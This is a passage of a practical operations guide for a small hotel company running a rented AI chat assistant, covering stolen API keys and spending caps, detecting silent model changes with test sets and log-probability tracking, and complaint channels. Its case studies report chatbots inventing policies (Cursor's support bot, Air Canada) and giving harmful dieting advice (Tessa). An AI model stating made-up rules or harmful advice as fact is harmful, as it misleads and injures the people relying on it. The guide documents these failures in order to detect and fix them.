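A thief's requests go straight to the provider without passing through the company's server. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, reports that thieves use stolen access themselves or resell it on a grey market of cut-price vendors. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges via Firebase API key* (May 2026), Rastgar reported a burst of charges totalling CA$2,918 during which his application logged no Gemini calls. A limit of 30 messages per guest would not have prevented these charges, because his server had no requests to count.

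The most detailed record of such a theft comes from a family tyre shop in Brazil. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the owner's son explains that he created an unrestricted key in 2021 to show Google Maps on the shop's website. In December 2025 he enabled Gemini for a small internal app, which also gave the old key access to Gemini. Somebody tested the key with one call a day on 8 and 9 June 2026, and with 104 calls on 10 June. The attack began three hours later, with 515,226 calls in the first hour and 78,886 in the second. Google charged the family's card four times in 31 minutes, in rising amounts, until the card reached its limit.

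An automatic warning of suspicious activity arrived about two hours after the attack, and the son disabled the service that evening, more than three hours after the last wave of calls. Nobody could have stopped this theft by watching the bill, because the billing data took ten hours to appear. An alert on the number of requests per key might have worked, if the provider updated its request counts promptly enough. The key was meant only for maps and should have made no Gemini requests, and the 104 test calls came three hours before the attack.

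The hotel company can do a quicker, two-minute check each week by adding up the cost column in its own records and comparing the total with the provider's figure. If the provider's figure is much higher, somebody may be using the key elsewhere. This check can reveal a slow theft, but not one that is over in two hours.

Logs help when the unwanted requests pass through the product. In *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, Yue (2026) describes finding a $600 charge on his card and wondering whether somebody had stolen his API key. His server logs showed that all the traffic came from one address belonging to Google's search crawler. One of his demonstration sites used Gemini to invent a new page for every visit, each with new links, so the crawler never ran out of pages. A limit on requests per address would have stopped this within minutes.

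### Key restrictions, prepaid credit and spending caps

The best protection is to keep the key on the company's server, so that guests' browsers never receive it. An API restriction limits which of the provider's services a key can use, and would have stopped the tyre shop's map key from working with Gemini. Google began requiring such restrictions for Gemini on 19 June 2026, nine days too late to protect the shop.

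Restrictions on where requests come from vary in strength. Many Google keys accept requests only from a named website, but a thief can easily fake that name, as the tyre shop's thread explains. A restriction to the server's own internet address is much harder to get around, because replies go to that address.

Deleting a stolen key may not stop the thief immediately. Johnson (2026), writing in The Register, reports that researchers at the security company Aikido could still use Google keys for up to 23 minutes after deleting them. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* describes a thief who spent about $150 a minute. At that rate, 23 minutes of use after deletion would cost about $3,450.

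Prepaid credit limits the loss to roughly what the company has paid in. Google's *Billing* lists a minimum purchase of $10 and a maximum balance of $5,000, and all keys on the account stop working when the balance reaches zero. Processing delays can push the balance slightly below zero, and Google then deducts the difference from the next purchase. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes a similar system. Both companies offer automatic reloading, which buys more credit whenever the balance runs low. Google recommends it to avoid interruptions, but it also lets a thief keep spending, so a company that turns it on needs a spending cap as well.

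A spending cap stops requests once the month's costs reach an amount the customer has chosen. Google introduced caps for Gemini projects in March 2026. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) says these caps take about ten minutes to stop requests, and that customers pay for anything spent in the meantime. On 28 July, Google announced caps in its general billing system too. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says these take effect "within minutes" for AI services. The general billing caps left their trial phase in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

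The newer caps react faster than the bill because they use estimated costs at list prices. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* still advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. Ten minutes of delay would have cost the victim of the $6,000 theft about $1,500, and the tyre shop about $2,000 at its first-hour rate of spending. Lowering a company's cap from €300 to €200 would hardly matter because most of the loss would come from the delay, but a loss of about €2,000 is still far better than one of €54,000.

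Other providers now offer similar controls, as OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Mistral AI's *Usage limits* explain.

| Provider | Monthly cap a customer can set | Ceiling the provider sets | Delay before requests stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For the organisation or one project | From $500, rising with use | Short, no figure given |
| Anthropic | For the organisation or one workspace | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 | No figure given |
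| Google AI Studio | For one project | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 and above | About 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud Billing | For one service in one project | The same as in AI Studio | "Within minutes" |
| Mistral AI | For one workspace | A monthly limit on text processed | No figure given |

The spending ceilings that providers set are poor protection because they rise automatically. Google raises an account to its highest tier once the customer has paid $1,000 in total for any Google Cloud services and 30 days have passed since the first payment. A business that pays $44 a month for web hosting, as the tyre shop did, would qualify in under two years without using AI. Anthropic also limits how fast an organisation's use can grow from one minute to the next, which should slow a thief, but the permitted increase varies by model and can change.

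OpenAI customers have to turn on the hard limit themselves, since a spending alert alone lets requests continue. These controls have changed over time. Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed an early project cap because it rejected requests above the limit. A forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, later quoted OpenAI's description of a monthly budget that only sent alerts. In May 2026, a user in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* reported spending $1,800 under a $1,000 cap. OpenAI's current instructions describe a working hard limit, but a company can test this for a few euros by setting a tiny cap on a test project and sending requests until they fail.

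### When a limit shuts out real guests

OpenAI warns that a hard limit can turn a billing problem into an outage. A limit also gives an attacker a way to shut down the product. Rastgar writes that a burst of requests made with his stolen key triggered a monthly cap and paused his service for legitimate users, although it is unclear why charges of CA$2,918 would reach a cap of CA$5,000. An attacker may not need a key, because a script that chats with the hotel assistant all night could use up the month's budget and leave guests without an assistant until the next month.

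Limits on each guest make this harder. At €150 a month for about 4,300 conversations of four messages, 30 messages cost about 26 cents. An attacker would need nearly 60 guest identities to waste €15 in a day, or somewhat fewer because later messages in a long chat cost more. If anyone can open a new chat without a booking number, the company also needs a limit per internet address.

The company can also set its limits in stages. Its own server sends an alert when the day's spending reaches €10, and if spending reaches €20, it replaces the assistant with a fallback page until midnight. The provider caps monthly spending at €300. Somebody who abuses the chat window every day would need at least 15 days to reach that cap, which gives the team time to block them. Someone who steals the API key can bypass the daily limit but not the monthly cap. Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026)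 recommends a separate project for each site or client. If the hotel company puts its experiments in their own project, a leaked test key can't use up the live assistant's cap. Google's prepaid credit doesn't offer this separation, because all projects on an account share one balance.

The fallback page should give the reception's phone number and a link to the ordinary booking form. Digital Matters also advises testing what the product does when it reaches the cap. Repeating the request won't help, so the server has to recognise the error caused by the cap and show the page immediately, instead of making the guest wait through several failed attempts.

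After a customer lifts one of Google Cloud's caps by hand, full service can take up to an hour to return, and the cap won't work again that month unless the customer also raises its amount. The company should therefore replace the stolen key first, then lift the cap and raise its amount at the same time. If it waits for the next month without replacing the key, the thief could start again when the cap resets on the first.

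Suppose the limits wrongly shut down the assistant for one day a year, and the extra phone calls cost €200. If a cap reduces the loss from a stolen key from €54,000 to €2,000, it is worth having if the chance of such a theft is above 0.4 per cent a year, or one in 260. Nobody has measured how likely such thefts are for small deployers, but Techzine reports that researchers at Truffle Security found 2,863 publicly visible Google keys that worked for Gemini, so exposed keys are not rare. The calculation would be different for a service that people depend on in an emergency. Such a service should have a person ready to take over before it has a cap.

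### Looking for anomalies in what guests write

Software can also search for anomalies in the conversations themselves. One method converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags conversations whose numbers are far from the usual ones. Another sorts conversations by topic and sends an alert when a topic suddenly becomes more common.

Neither method works well as an alert at 1,000 conversations a week. A false answer about cancellation fees looks much like a true one, so the first method will mostly flag guests who write in a rare language or ask about something unusual. For the second method, suppose that 20 conversations a week normally concern parking. Chance alone makes this number vary by four or five from week to week. A common rule is to send an alert when a count exceeds its average by three times that variation, which here means at least 34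 conversations. If a mistake on the website caused ten more guests a week to ask about parking, this rule would probably miss it. A threshold of twice the variation would catch more problems, but across 50 topics it would produce about one false alarm a week.

The company could still add a few of the most unusual conversations to the weekly reading, where a false alarm takes up about a minute. It doesn't need to build anything to detect unusual costs, because Google Cloud already compares each project's daily AI costs with its past costs. A stolen key can increase a small company's spending several hundredfold, and a fixed threshold is enough to detect that.

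### Weekly hours for alerts and limits

Setting everything up would take the hotel company about six hours, or €240:

- one hour to restrict the key, separate the test project and set the provider's cap;
- two hours for the alerts on errors, response time, cost, blocked outputs and silence;
- two hours for the limits on messages, cancellations and daily spending;
- one hour to write the fallback page and test it.

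The alerts should go to two people's phones, because one of them may be on holiday. If the team works during the 50 busy hours, nobody is on duty for the other 70 per cent of the week, so the limits have to work without anyone's help then.

After that, the work takes about ten hours a year, or 12 minutes a week, and costs roughly €410 a year. This assumes ten false alarms and 12 real ones a year at 15 minutes each, a ten-minute test every month, a quarterly check of the provider's current limits, and the weekly comparison of costs. If the company can spare only one hour at first, it should restrict the key and set the cap.

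## Noticing that a rented model has changed

Error alerts and spending limits will not show that a provider's model has started giving worse answers. When answers get worse, the company also has to find out whether the model has changed, since guests may have started asking harder questions.

### Four kinds of change

An announced new version is the easiest change to notice, but the model's name doesn't always change with the version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while users of the coding tool Codex stayed on the July version, which has the same name. A newer model can also be worse at using tools. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on identical tasks. The newer model's rate of exact duplicate tool calls was 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points higher, and its rate of trying to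 reverse a value it had written was 1.8 to 3.8 points higher. Such a reversal in the hotel assistant could mean moving a stay to Friday and then back again.

Providers also make changes without announcing them. They may replace the software that runs the model, compress the model to save money or edit hidden instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X received altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

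A serving fault is an unintended change in which an error in the provider's machines or software spoils some answers. The last kind of change, drift in what users send, occurs independently of the provider. If the hotels start accepting dogs, guests will ask about dogs, and the assistant may have no document on the subject.

| Change | Score on a fixed set of prompts | Where else the company might notice it |
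|---|---|---|
| Announced new version | May change on the day of the switch | The provider's announcement |
| Unannounced change | May change overnight | The model's log probabilities, if the provider returns them |
| Serving fault | Often stays the same, because only some answers are bad | Complaints, and later the provider's status page |
| Drift in guests' messages | Stays the same | The weekly reading |

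### What a fixed version guarantees

Providers typically let customers request a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, so that a new release doesn't replace it automatically. This is worth doing because the company can then choose when to switch and test the new version first. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that customers have no practical way to verify that the model behind the name stays the same. They found no shift in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, but did find one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

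Commey notes that an unchanged model's answers can differ slightly even when a developer sets the randomness of its word choice to zero, partly because the provider processes requests in batches. Fixing the version also doesn't fix settings that the company hasn't chosen itself, such as how long the model reasons before answering, so the server should send these settings with every request. The fixed version is available only until the provider retires it.

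### Building a reference test set

A reference test set is a fixed list of prompts with known good answers. Because the prompts stay the same from run to run, a change in the score can't come from drift in what guests ask.

The hotel company can build its set from the weekly reading. After four weeks, a colleague has read 200 conversations, and if about a quarter of them got a note, there are nearly 50 failures to choose from. The colleague picks 35, covering every group of failures, and adds 15 ordinary questions that the assistant answers well, since a new model may get those wrong too. The colleague removes names and contact details before adding anything to the set.

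For each prompt, the company saves the complete request that its server sent. It replays these requests with the tools disconnected, so no test can cancel a real booking. Where possible, ordinary code checks the result, for example that the reply contains €90 or that the model requests the date change exactly once. A person or a tested grader has to mark open-ended replies as pass or fail.

The company should run the set every week, and also before it switches to another model version or puts a system prompt edit live. Prompt edits can do surprising damage. When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the number of document-based questions it passed fell from 26 out of 30 to nine. To test a system prompt edit, the company changes only the system prompt in the saved requests. The document passages in these requests never change, so the test can't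 detect a wrong rule added to the live cancellation page.

### How large a drop 50 prompts can detect

Suppose the assistant normally passes 90 per cent of the tests, or 45 out of 50. Chance will produce 43 in some weeks and 47 in others. If each answer independently has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the score will be 40 or lower in 2.5 per cent of weeks, or about once a year. A score of 40 is therefore a reasonable threshold for an alert. The table compares this rule with two larger tests that have similar false-alarm rates.

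| True pass rate | 50 prompts, run once (alert at 40 or fewer) | 100 prompts, run once (alert at 83 or fewer) | 50 prompts, run five times (alert at 215 or fewer of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, no change | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 85% | 21% | 33% | 70% |
| 80% | 56% | 81% | over 99% |
| 75% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |

Running 50 prompts once will usually detect a drop of 15 points, but it will detect a 10-point drop only about half the time and mostly miss a 5-point drop. Commey suggests 100 examples as a practical lower bound for a new product. More prompts cover more kinds of failure, but somebody has to write them. Running 50 prompts five times detects a general decline better than running 100 once, and needs no extra writing. At the hotel company's usual cost of about 0.6 cents per model call, those 250 calls cost €1.45 a week.

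The company can also replace prompts that the assistant passes or fails unpredictably. If the assistant then normally passes 98 per cent of the prompts, an alert set at four failures in a single run of 50 will detect a ten-point drop 87 per cent of the time, with about one false alarm a year.

A serious change can be hard to see in the total score if it affects only a few prompts. Suppose the company can afford only one run a week, and this week 41 of the 50 prompts pass. With a normal pass rate of 90 per cent, nine or more failures would occur by chance in about three weeks a year, so the total is weak evidence of a change. But only six of the nine failures are on prompts that often fail. The other three prompts had passed every week until now, and all concern confirmation before a cancellation. The colleague runs those three another ten times each, and only 12 of the 30 answers pass. Even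 if the true pass rate for these prompts had been as low as 80 per cent all along, a result this poor would occur by chance about twice in a million attempts. The saved requests are the same as before, so something has changed at the provider.

The 30 new answers are important because the first three failures stood out as the most suspicious of 50 results, and an unusual pattern is easy to find in that many results after the fact.

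### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper way to detect a change, and it doesn't require anybody to judge an answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. Most changes to a model shift these numbers slightly for any prompt, so the researchers send only the letter "x" and request a single token in reply.

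The numbers also fluctuate between identical requests, so a permutation test checks whether a difference is larger than the usual fluctuation:

1. Send "x" ten times now and ten times later, and save the log probabilities each time.
2. For each token, calculate its average log probability in each group of ten.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
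4. Mix the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often the random splits give an S at least as large as the real one. If they rarely do, the model or the system that serves it has probably changed.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. In a comparison between an altered model and an unaltered one, the method gave the altered model the higher score 91.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.8 per cent for repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 67.0 per cent for comparing longer replies to 25 prompts. The gap between the first two figures could be due to chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling costs $0.14 a year with log probabilities, compared with $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies.

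They then tracked 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months in total. They flagged a change only if S was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 were in models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody has confirmed what happened. Of the providers they contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

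None of the 37 changes occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers observed those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, which is only enough to rule out with 95 per cent confidence rates above about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. A customer of OpenAI could still see a change of this size every two or three years.

A small company can use the method only if its provider returns log probabilities. In 2025, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, did so. They included all the available xAI models, several from OpenAI, including the GPT-4.1 series, and many open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The ten providers that the researchers tracked didn't include Anthropic or Google. Support can change at short notice. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for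 GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not for direct requests. Even with 16 tokens, hourly checks would cost under $2 a year. The hotel company can check whether its current model returns log probabilities by sending one request that asks for them.

A shift in the numbers is a good reason to run the 50 prompts that day instead of waiting for the weekly run, though it doesn't show whether the answers have become better or worse.

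### Three faults at Anthropic

The best-documented case of an unchanged model giving worse answers occurred at Anthropic in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's account.

The first fault began on 5 August and lasted 30 days. Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16 per cent of requests went wrong in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong server, so the fault could affect a user's whole conversation. It barely affected customers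 who rented the model through Amazon or Google, peaking at 0.18 per cent of requests at Amazon and less than 0.0004 per cent at Google.

The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. It affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September and two larger models for three days. The third fault, an error in a compiler (the software that translates a program for a particular chip), sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Anthropic undid the change that exposed this error, on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Claude Opus 3.

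Users noticed these problems before Anthropic understood them. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. The company explained that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Complaints increased on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since made plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

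A weekly reference test would probably have missed most of this as well. When 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, a run of 50 prompts includes at least one of them only about one time in three. If the test ran in the worst hour, and half of the misrouted answers that would normally have passed failed, the pass rate would fall from 90 to about 83 per cent, and a single run would raise an alert about one time in three. Foreign characters are easier to catch, because ordinary code can check every live reply for them at no cost. Staying on a fixed model version would have prevented none of the three faults.

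### Similar cases in 2026

A similar decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026 had a different origin. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product built around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April, after users complained.
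- On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning after every turn in any session that had once been idle for an hour. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, and removed it four days later when a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop.

The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and several users cancelled their subscriptions.

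Anthropic says its API was not affected, so a company sending its own prompts straight to the model would not have had the problem. The episode still matters to small deployers because they also edit prompts and trim old messages to save money. The short-reply instruction looked harmless after several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

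Status pages give less warning of model changes than their headlines suggest. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, concerned failed requests, which an ordinary error alert would catch. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from 27 October, initially gave no cause and didn't specify whether answers had become worse or just slower. When a notice like this appears, the company can run its 50 prompts in a few minutes to check how well its own product is working.

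### Can drift detection wait?

A small team can safely postpone statistical drift monitoring, in which software compares the mix of this week's messages or answers with earlier weeks. Someone has to choose what to compare, set thresholds and investigate every alert, and most small shifts would be as hard to tell from chance as the ten extra parking questions. Repeated benchmarking is also hard to keep up. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The weekly reading is enough to catch drift in what guests ask, especially if the reader notes questions that no document answers.

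The fixed prompts should be in use by the end of the first month. They are probably most valuable for testing the hotel company's own changes. The company makes three or four changes a week to its prompts, documents, tools or model, and the test set can catch bad prompt edits and model switches before any guest is affected. The strongest objection to also running the set weekly is that it may find nothing for years, since providers may rarely change a fixed version and 50 prompts can miss intermittent faults. However, the weekly run is nearly free once the script exists.

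### Weekly hours for the reference test set

Building the set would take the hotel company about five hours, or €200. It would spend three hours choosing the prompts and defining their expected results, one writing the script, and one running the first tests and correcting the scoring.

The script then runs automatically every Monday, and a colleague spends five minutes on the results. Replacing a few outdated prompts takes another 15 minutes a month, and the one or two false alarms a year take half an hour each. If the company also moves to a new model version twice a year and spends two hours comparing answers each time, the total is 12 hours a year, or 14 minutes a week. Including €76 for model calls, this costs about €556 a year.

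If the test has a 70 per cent chance of revealing a harmful change (s = 0.7) and the other factors are the same as for the weekly reading, it averts about 28 per cent of the loss that remains after the reading. It pays for itself if it averts that share of the loss from one €5,000 failure every two years. A team that edits its prompt once a quarter could skip the weekly run and test only before each change.

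## Complaints and abuse reports

Users' reports helped Anthropic find the faults of August 2025. A hotel guest who paid a fee after the assistant said it wouldn't apply has equally useful evidence, but the hotel company can use it only if the guest has somewhere to send it and a person reads it.

### Five kinds of message

| Message | Who sends it | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating click | A user, with a thumb up or down beside an answer | Add the conversation to the weekly reading |
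| Complaint | A user who wants something put right | Settle the case, then look for other guests with the same problem |
| Abuse report | Anyone who says that the product caused harm or that somebody is misusing it | Stop the harm, then investigate |
| Security report | Usually a researcher or customer who has found a way in | Close the hole, then check who else has used it |
| Formal incident report | The company itself, to an authority | Send the facts by the legal deadline, if a law applies |

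Sidhu and colleagues distinguish formal reports from the messages that affected people send, which range from bug reports to calls to the police. They point out that some harms are so spread out that the company can learn of them only from such messages.

Senders won't always know which kind of message they are writing. At the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant found it unclear where to report a model's behaviour and where to report an ordinary security flaw. A small company should therefore accept all messages at one address and sort them itself.

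### The smallest working channel

A "Report a problem" link beside each answer opens a form with one text box and a tick box for attaching the conversation. The form includes a note that a member of staff will read the report. If the guest ticks the box, the server adds the conversation identifier, so staff can open the whole trace and the guest doesn't need to take screenshots. The server also exempts that conversation from automatic deletion until somebody closes the case. Guests can also send the form without attaching the conversation.

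People who have never used the chat need an email address for complaints, which the company can list on its website and each hotel's contact page. For example, if the assistant shows one guest another guest's booking, the person harmed isn't in the conversation. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can.

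One named colleague reads the messages every working day, and a deputy covers absences. The assistant must not answer or close reports, since they may be about the assistant itself. Whoever reads a message assigns it one of three levels. The response times below are judgements based on how quickly each kind of failure causes harm.

| Level | Example | A person responds within | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
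| Urgent | Somebody is in danger, or strangers can see guests' data | One hour while the team is working | Disable the feature that is causing the harm |
| Serious | A guest has lost money or a room | One working day | Put the guest right and search for others |
| Minor | A link is missing, or a reply is curt | One week | Add the conversation to the weekly reading |

Nobody is on duty for 70 per cent of the week, so the form needs a second tick box for reporting danger or exposed data. Ticking it should send a message to the same two phones that receive the automatic alerts. The form should also give reception's phone number so that a guest in trouble at night doesn't have to wait for a software company to respond.

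Every case ends with a written outcome. A few lines in a shared file are enough to record what the sender reported, what the reader found, what the company changed and what it told the sender.

### One report about a cancellation fee

On Monday morning, somebody restores last year's cancellation page by mistake, and two guests an hour start seeing the outdated rule. One cancels that evening because the assistant has told her it is free. On Tuesday the hotel charges her €90. At four o'clock she returns to the chat, opens the form, writes "You said this was free" and attaches the conversation.

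The named reader is on holiday, so the deputy opens the report at 4.20 and marks it as serious. The trace confirms the promise and shows that the search returned version 6 of the cancellation page instead of the current version 7. The deputy restores version 7, asks the assistant the same question and gets the right answer. The deputy then searches the week's records for version 6 and finds 35 conversations, including hers. The deputy refunds the €90, replies to her and sends a correction to the other 34 guests. The case has taken 45 minutes.

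The written outcome is a request for a programmer to make the server warn the team whenever an older version replaces a newer one. Normally the deputy would add her question to the reference test set, since Anthropic recommends turning user-reported failures into tests, but that wouldn't prevent a repeat here because the set doesn't cover the live page.

Without her report, the company would probably have found the mistake during its weekly reading on Friday evening, after about 100 guests had seen it.

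### Air Canada, Tessa and Cursor

Air Canada learned of its chatbot's false refund rule from the customer who had relied on it, and the dispute lasted another year. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on 11 November 2022 and applied for the reduced fare six days later. After earlier emails with the airline, Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but added that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada says it offered a $200 coupon, but it did not refund the difference in fare. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

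A form that attached the conversation could have shown staff the chatbot's words on 17 November, 80 days before the screenshot. It would not have shortened the year-long dispute that followed, because the airline knew about the mistake and still refused to pay. The hotel company can avoid this by letting whoever reads complaints refund up to a fixed amount, such as €500, without approval. The decision doesn't record when the chatbot stopped giving the false rule, so it doesn't show whether the complaint protected other travellers.

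Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. The company Cass ran it free of charge. On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried it. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. Maxwell posted a warning on Instagram. The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) reports that NEDA's vice president for communications commented, "this is a flat out lie", and then asked for screenshots. Maxwell sent them, and NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours.

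The public denial probably delayed the response by only hours, but there had been earlier warnings. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) dates the first to October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity sent screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Somebody quickly removed that wording. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA reported a similar event in early 2023 and Cass fixed it right away. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which event he means. After Maxwell's warning, Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that "until yesterday we hadn't seen that kind of commentary" (The Washington Times, 2023).

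Even with a better channel, the October complaint may not have been enough to protect users sooner. Rauws says the snack advice came from a prewritten script, while the early 2023 answer came from a newer feature that generated its own text. (NEDA says Cass added this feature without telling it, and Rauws says the contract covered it.) The early 2023 report is therefore the more important missed chance. If NEDA and Cass had shared a written outcome of that report, both would have known that Tessa could now generate its own answers, and somebody could have spent ten minutes asking it about weight loss. They seem to have fixed individual answers without looking for others like them.

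At Cursor, an AI programming tool, the complaint channel itself failed. In April 2025 a software fault logged customers out when they switched between computers. Customers who wrote to support got a reply from a bot called "Sam" stating that Cursor allowed only "one device per subscription", as quoted by eWeek. No such rule existed, and freeCodeCamp reports that several users got the same invented rule.

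Customers exposed the mistake by comparing their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users cancelled their subscriptions before co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes his first response, "We have no such policy", and reports that the company refunded the customer who had raised the issue, fixed the fault and began to label AI replies.

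A working complaints channel would very probably have shortened this failure. Customers had already written to the company, and an employee who read two of their emails would have known that the rule was false. The company might also have found the fault that logged them out sooner. Labelling the replies helps customers decide how much to trust them, but it doesn't send complaints to a person. Cursor's maker had annual revenue of $100 million, so a lack of money hardly explains why no employee caught the failure first.

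### Two small companies in 2026

Bondu, the toy startup, learned of its open administration console from two outside researchers in January 2026. Parents didn't normally use that console, so a report button in their app would have been little help. A published address for security reports can save days between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. It doesn't help before an outsider looks, and in Bondu's case only the company's own login test could have found the flaw during that time.

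A complaint channel would not have helped the British shop whose chatbot offered an 80 per cent discount, because the only person who knew about the failure was the customer who hoped to profit from it.

### Are users the best detectors?

The argument for relying on users has four premises:

1. A user is present in every conversation, while the hotel company's staff read only 40 of 1,000.
2. Users can tell when an answer has failed them, because they know what they wanted and what happened afterwards.
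3. Users who notice a failure report it.
4. The company reads the reports and acts on them.

If all four were true, a complaint address would find nearly every failure for very little money.

An experiment supports part of premise 2. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to improve faulty answers with or without a comment about the fault. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, a larger model resolved the user's issue 89 per cent of the time with the comment and 70 per cent without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. When only the revision written with the comment resolved the issue, a strong grader preferred that revision 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. An automated grader can therefore miss the fault that the user noticed.

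The figures from real conversations are uncertain because another model judged whether each issue was resolved, and its judgements agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Agreement was good in a separate test with planted errors. In that test, comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent and the smaller model's from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent, but a model wrote those comments.

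All these comments concern faults that somebody had already recognised. A guest who reads a false cancellation rule has no reason to doubt it until the hotel charges a fee. Users may also like a harmful answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

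Premise 1 overlooks people outside the conversation, such as the guest whose booking a stranger reads. Premise 3 is the weakest, at least for ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used an AI assistant for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6 per cent of 36,000 turns, and in about 2 per cent of conversations. Hotel guests may behave differently, and someone who has lost a room is far more likely to complain than someone who got a clumsy answer.

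Low reporting rates matter less when a fault affects many people. The formula used for the weekly sample also gives the chance of at least one report, with the number of affected guests replacing the number of conversations read. The table assumes that 2 per cent of affected guests report a fault if all of them recognise it, and 0.2 per cent if only a tenth do.

| Guests affected in a week | Chance of a report if guests recognise the fault | Chance if one in ten recognises it |
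|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |

Complaints would catch an obvious fault that appears in one conversation in ten about as often as the weekly reading, which has a 72 per cent chance of catching it. They would do much worse with a subtle fault.

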